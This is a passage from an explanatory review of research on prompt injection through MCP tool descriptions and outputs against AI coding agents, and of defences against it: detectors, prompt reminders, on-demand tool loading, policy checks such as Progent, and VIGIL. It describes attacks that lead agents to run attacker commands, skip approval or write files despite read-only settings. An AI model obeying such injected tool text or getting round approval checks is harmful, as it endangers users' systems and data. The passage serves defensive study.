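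They found, though, that an agent should not rely on the provider to check tool calls. Interfaces for OpenAI, Gemini and Grok models checked the name of the requested tool against the agent's list, but Anthropic's did not. Some agents that used their own tool-call format also skipped the check. If an attacker got the model to produce a correctly formatted call, one of these agents would write a file even in read-only mode, with its file-writing tool disabled.

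In the DoS attack, the parser rejects a call that the agent should have been able to make, because the format is wrong. The attack in *Takedown* is roughly the reverse, since the software accepts a correctly formatted call that it should have refused. Strict format checking therefore does little for security unless the agent also checks whether it should allow the call. Switching to a provider's interface would probably not rule out stalling either, since Cursor and Copilot both stalled in Liu et al.'s tests even though, unlike Cline, they send tool descriptions in a separate field of the request.

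Lee and colleagues also set a stricter standard for success than Liu et al. or Xie et al., counting an attack as complete only if it needed no approval or other action from the user beyond ordinary use of the agent. They achieved arbitrary command execution on five of the eight agents. The attacker did not need to get a malicious tool installed, because the instructions could arrive in a web page or even a file name. In one case, the injected text got the model to mark a command as not needing approval, which is possible when the model sets that field itself, as it does in Cline. *Takedown* shows that such attacks were possible on these agents but not how often they would work, since it gives no success rates comparable to those for RCE-2.

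## Which defences worked, and what newer agents changed

The simplest defence is to scan incoming text and block anything that looks like an attack. Liu et al. tried this with the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels text as harmless or as a likely attack. It missed the DoS text for all seven products. It caught the RCE text for Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot and Trae, but missed it for Cline and Windsurf. The seventh product, Cherry Studio, can't run commands. Cline and Windsurf both write tool descriptions into the system prompt itself, so differences in formatting may have caused those misses.

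The DoS result is easier to explain. A DoS description consists mostly of instructions for formatting tool calls, as a legitimate description might, and contains no dangerous command for a classifier to detect.

Claude Code already had a guard model that checked commands, but its verdict was only advisory, so the main model could run a command the guard had flagged as unsafe.

Liu et al. also put a reminder at the start of the system prompt, telling the model that its tools might contain malicious instructions and that it should check for them and refuse. They tested the reminder on simulated agents and counted it as successful only if it held in all ten trials, so an agent–model pair that blocked nine attacks out of ten counted as a failure. By this standard, the reminder stopped no DoS attack and blocked RCE-2 on 8 of 25 pairs. The reminder may not have caused all eight successes, because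 one was GPT-5 on Cline, where RCE-2 had never worked in the main tests, which used no reminder.

Defences written into the prompt tend to fail once attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers used a search program to adapt the attacks to each defence, more than 95% succeeded against both.

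### Better detectors, but easy targets

Xie et al. tested more detectors in 2026, starting with perplexity filters. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens *t*₁ … *t*ₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A filter blocks text above a chosen score. This can catch attacks that a computer has optimised into near-gibberish, but the filters caught none of Xie et al.'s attack texts, presumably because those are fluent English in the style of tool documentation.

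Other detectors did much better. The 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard missed only the tool return written for Cline, and two scanners designed to inspect tools flagged the attack texts for all six agents. But Xie et al. did not write these texts to avoid detection. A real attacker could download Prompt Guard and reword a description until it passed, so these results are probably close to the best such detectors can do. ToolLeak's request for text in a tool argument looks much like any other argument description, and both detectors that Xie et al. tried on it classified it as normal.

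Detectors can also block harmless text. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included a classifier of this kind in its comparison of defences. With Qwen3-Max, the classifier cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 79.6% to 43.9%, and 47.2% of attacks through tools still succeeded. A different classifier might do better, but even a high detection rate is weak evidence that a detector is useful unless its false-alarm rate is also known.

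### Showing the model only tool names at first

Older releases of Cursor and Claude Code put the full description of every connected tool into the prompt from the start. Newer ones load descriptions on demand, which Xie et al. call progressive disclosure. The model first sees little more than the tools' names and has to look up a tool's description before using it. RCE-2 relies on a description that tells the model to call the malicious tool before doing anything else. If the model has no reason to look that tool up, it never reads the instruction.

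Both companies give efficiency, not security, as the reason for the change. In *Dynamic context discovery*, a post for Cursor, Katz writes that Cursor now stores tool descriptions as files and gives the model only a little text up front, including the tools' names. In runs that called an MCP tool, this reduced the agent's token use by 46.9%. Claude Code gained its version, tool search, in January 2026, according to an announcement quoted in Cyrus' *What is MCP Tool Search?*. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives the example of five common servers whose tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work.

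The design is meant to save space, so agents may not use it in some cases where it would help security. Anthropic's documentation lists several exceptions to tool search, including Microsoft Foundry deployments hosted on Azure, where Claude Code loads every definition up front. Users can also choose a setting that withholds definitions only if they would fill a certain share of the context window. The Model Context Protocol project similarly suggests that developers set a threshold of perhaps 1% to 5% of the window. A user with a few small tools, one of them malicious, could stay below that threshold, and the model would then read the malicious description at the start of every task.

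An attacker could also write a tool that the model is likely to look up. Anthropic's search matches the agent's query against tool names and descriptions, and by default loads up to five of the most relevant tools. Their definitions stay in the context until the software condenses that part of the conversation. A description full of words from common programming tasks might get into many conversations, much as the malicious tools in *Les Dissonances* got into workflows by looking useful. Loading descriptions on demand also does not filter the output of a tool that the user has an ordinary reason to call.

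### The change of release and the change of model

The strongest evidence for the new design comes from running the same two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, on older and newer agent releases. On Cursor, RCE-2's success rate fell from 1.0 with both models to 0.1 and 0.2. On Claude Code, it fell from 0.6 and 0.7 to zero. On Cline, which had not adopted on-demand descriptions, it stayed at 0.9 and 1.0.

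Small samples can't easily explain these drops. The smallest drop was from six successes in ten attempts to none, for Sonnet 4 on Claude Code. If the new release had made no difference, the chance of all six successes falling in the ten older attempts would be about 1 in 185. The models were the same, so something about the newer products made them safer against this attack.

On-demand descriptions are the most plausible cause, but the releases differ in other ways. Cursor went from version 1.7.39 to 3.3.30, and Claude Code from 2.0.37 to 2.1.138. Katz's post describes several other changes to how Cursor manages context, such as writing long tool outputs to files instead of the prompt. The vendors may also have reworded their system prompts or added checks without announcing it. A cleaner test would run a single release with on-demand descriptions on and then off, which Claude Code's settings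 allow.

Whether RCE-2 worked on the new releases of Cline and Windsurf, neither of which had the redesign, depended on the backend model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the attack never worked on either agent. On Cline, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reduced the success rate from 1.0 to zero. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack worked every time on both agents and on Trae. Xie et al. conclude that architecture is decisive and that agents without the redesign remain exposed "regardless of the backend", but these results contradict the second claim.

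Either the product or the model seems able to stop this attack. The redesign appears to protect users whose model would otherwise comply, which matters because many products let users choose their model. Cline and Windsurf users depend much more on the model they choose. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also weaken Liu et al.'s suggestion that more capable models are easier to hijack.

The zero success rates are limited evidence of safety, because ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26% (the one-sided 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). For Claude Code, pooling the attempts with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 gives twenty failures, which lowers the bound to about 14% if the true rate is the same for both models. An attacker whose tool reaches thousands of people could do a lot of damage even with a much lower success rate.

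A model that resists one attack text may still comply with another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that share notes while searching for effective attack texts, and reports that prompt injection remains a threat to even the most robust models when they face the study's strongest attackers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so Xie et al.'s rates no longer describe the newest models. Xie et al. also did not retest Copilot on any 2026 release.

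### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach is to limit the damage the model can do if an attacker fools it. With a command allowlist, the agent's software runs only the commands on a fixed list. This is stronger than writing the same restriction into the system prompt, where the model may ignore it, or letting the model decide which commands need approval, as Cline does. But a coding agent needs to install packages and run tests, and both can execute code from files that an attacker has influenced. A list short enough to be safe would probably block much of the agent's ordinary work. Xie et al. treat such safeguards as partial defences.

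There is some evidence that rules enforced outside the model hold up better when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences, using a language model to improve the attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but only one of those five, Progent, did the same against the improved attacks. Progent checks each tool call against a policy that limits which tools the agent may use and with what arguments.

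*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested Progent, on simulated banking, Slack and workspace tasks. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written by hand to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. That lower figure may partly reflect a weak attack, since a good adaptive attack would normally do at least as well as the standard one. The workspace tasks add little evidence, because no attack worked on them even without Progent. The study calls the contrast with other defences suggestive, not conclusive. Neither test involved a coding agent, whose command tool is much harder to cover with a narrow policy than a bank transfer is.

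Human approval is the other obvious limit on these attacks. The Model Context Protocol specification requires agents to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, though it adds that the protocol can't enforce this. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious tool description can influence the agent before the user is asked to approve a call. It also warns that a person who approves commands in an unfamiliar programming language may become a "rubber stamp". RCE-2 is well suited to exploiting such a user because it presents the attacker's command as a routine setup step. Liu et al. and Xie et al. ran the attacks themselves, so their results can't show how often an ordinary user would notice them.

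### What the MCP specification requires

Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, released on 28 July 2026, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour, such as annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels a server can use to state, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it may delete something. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that they are only hints and are not guaranteed to be accurate.

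This rule is sensible but doesn't help much against hijacking. An agent's software can ignore a label that marks a tool as harmless, but the model has to read the ordinary description to know how to use the tool. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification applies its binding rule only to annotations and doesn't explain how a model should read a description without being influenced by it.

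The same page advises developers to show users a tool's inputs before sending them, which could expose a ToolLeak request, and to validate tool results before passing them to the model. It also recommends giving the model tools' error messages so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when a tool has really failed, but Li and Gao exploited the same route with their fake errors. If validation checks only a result's structure, it can miss a malicious instruction in a correctly structured error message.

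Liu et al. suggest using provenance (where a text came from) to decide how strictly an agent checks a tool. An agent could apply stricter checks to tools from unknown sources and lighter ones to signed or authenticated tools. This would make it harder to impersonate a known developer, but a signature doesn't show that the developer is honest. Lighter checks could also let malicious tools through if an attacker took over a trusted developer's account.

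### Separating instructions from data

Xie et al. trace the problem to the lack of a clean boundary between instructions and data, and point to two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that try to teach models to separate them. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores an injected instruction. Both are hard to apply to tools, because a good agent has to follow some of the advice that tools return.

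VIGIL, which Lin and colleagues designed for attacks through tools, lets the agent consider such advice but checks each action before carrying it out. First, a language model reads only the user's request and writes down constraints on what the agent may do. A second component rewrites tool descriptions and returns as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency. The agent then proposes several possible sequences of actions without carrying any of them out. For each sequence *τ*, a verifier applies two tests:

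*V*(*τ*, *C*, *q*) = *V*_compliance(*M*_τ, *C*) ∧ *V*_entailment(*τ*, *q*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *C* is the set of constraints, and *M*_τ summarises what the actions would do. The first test checks whether the actions obey the constraints, and the second checks whether the request requires them. The agent goes ahead only if both tests pass, and otherwise tries another approach. If a user asked for a maze game, the verifier should reject a command to download and run an unrelated script.

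Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 959 attacks with malicious text in a tool's description, its normal output or an error message. The table compares VIGIL with three other defences. Tool-Filter uses the user's first request to choose which tools to permit, CaMeL fixes a plan before the agent acts, and DRIFT updates its security rules as the task proceeds. "Completed under attack" means the agent finished the user's task and resisted the attack. All figures are percentages.

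| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3-Max | Completed under attack, Qwen3-Max | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3-Max | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Completed under attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 16.0 | 79.6 | 58.9 | 12.9 | 65.3 |
| Tool-Filter | 20.1 | 5.1 | 45.9 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 49.0 |
| CaMeL | 25.3 | 11.7 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 10.7 | 30.8 |
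| DRIFT | 32.6 | 14.6 | 76.5 | 33.1 | 15.9 | 55.1 |
| VIGIL | 8.1 | 27.5 | 74.5 | 12.0 | 18.5 | 40.8 |

VIGIL had the lowest attack success rate with both models. CaMeL stopped every attack placed in ordinary data, such as emails, but more than a quarter of the attacks through tools succeeded against it, so attacks through tools need separate testing.

VIGIL's effect on ordinary tasks depends heavily on the model. With Qwen3-Max, the agent completed almost as many of these tasks as it did without a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share it completed fell by more than a third, which Lin and colleagues call a moderate trade-off. They also write that VIGIL beat strict isolation methods by a wide margin on this measure. However, Tool-Filter did better with Gemini. Even in VIGIL's best case, the agent finished the user's task safely in only 27.5% of attacks.

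VIGIL reduced the success rate of instructions in normal tool outputs, the second half of RCE-2, to zero with both models. It did worst against descriptions that made a malicious tool look attractive without giving any order, which still worked in 24.0% of cases with Qwen3-Max and 38.0% with Gemini. VIGIL can remove a command from a description, but a false claim that a tool has better features looks like any other statement about the tool.

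Lin and colleagues also removed VIGIL's parts one at a time in tests with Qwen3-Max. Without the verifier, attack success rose from 8.1% to 45.1%, and without the rewriting step it rose to 24.2%. Preventing the agent from exploring several routes left security almost unchanged, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 27.5% to 9.1%. This suggests that much of VIGIL's advantage over stricter defences comes from letting the agent try again after it rejects a bad action.

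It is unclear how well VIGIL would work for coding. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that exploring many routes can take a lot of computation, and that constraints fixed at the start don't suit open-ended tasks well. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test may not know in advance which packages or commands the repair will need, so the verifier would have to decide whether an unexpected setup command is part of the job. The main experiments also include no attacks designed to get past VIGIL. The rewriting step and the verifier both rely on language models, and an attacker could look for a false statement that the rewriting step leaves in and the verifier accepts.
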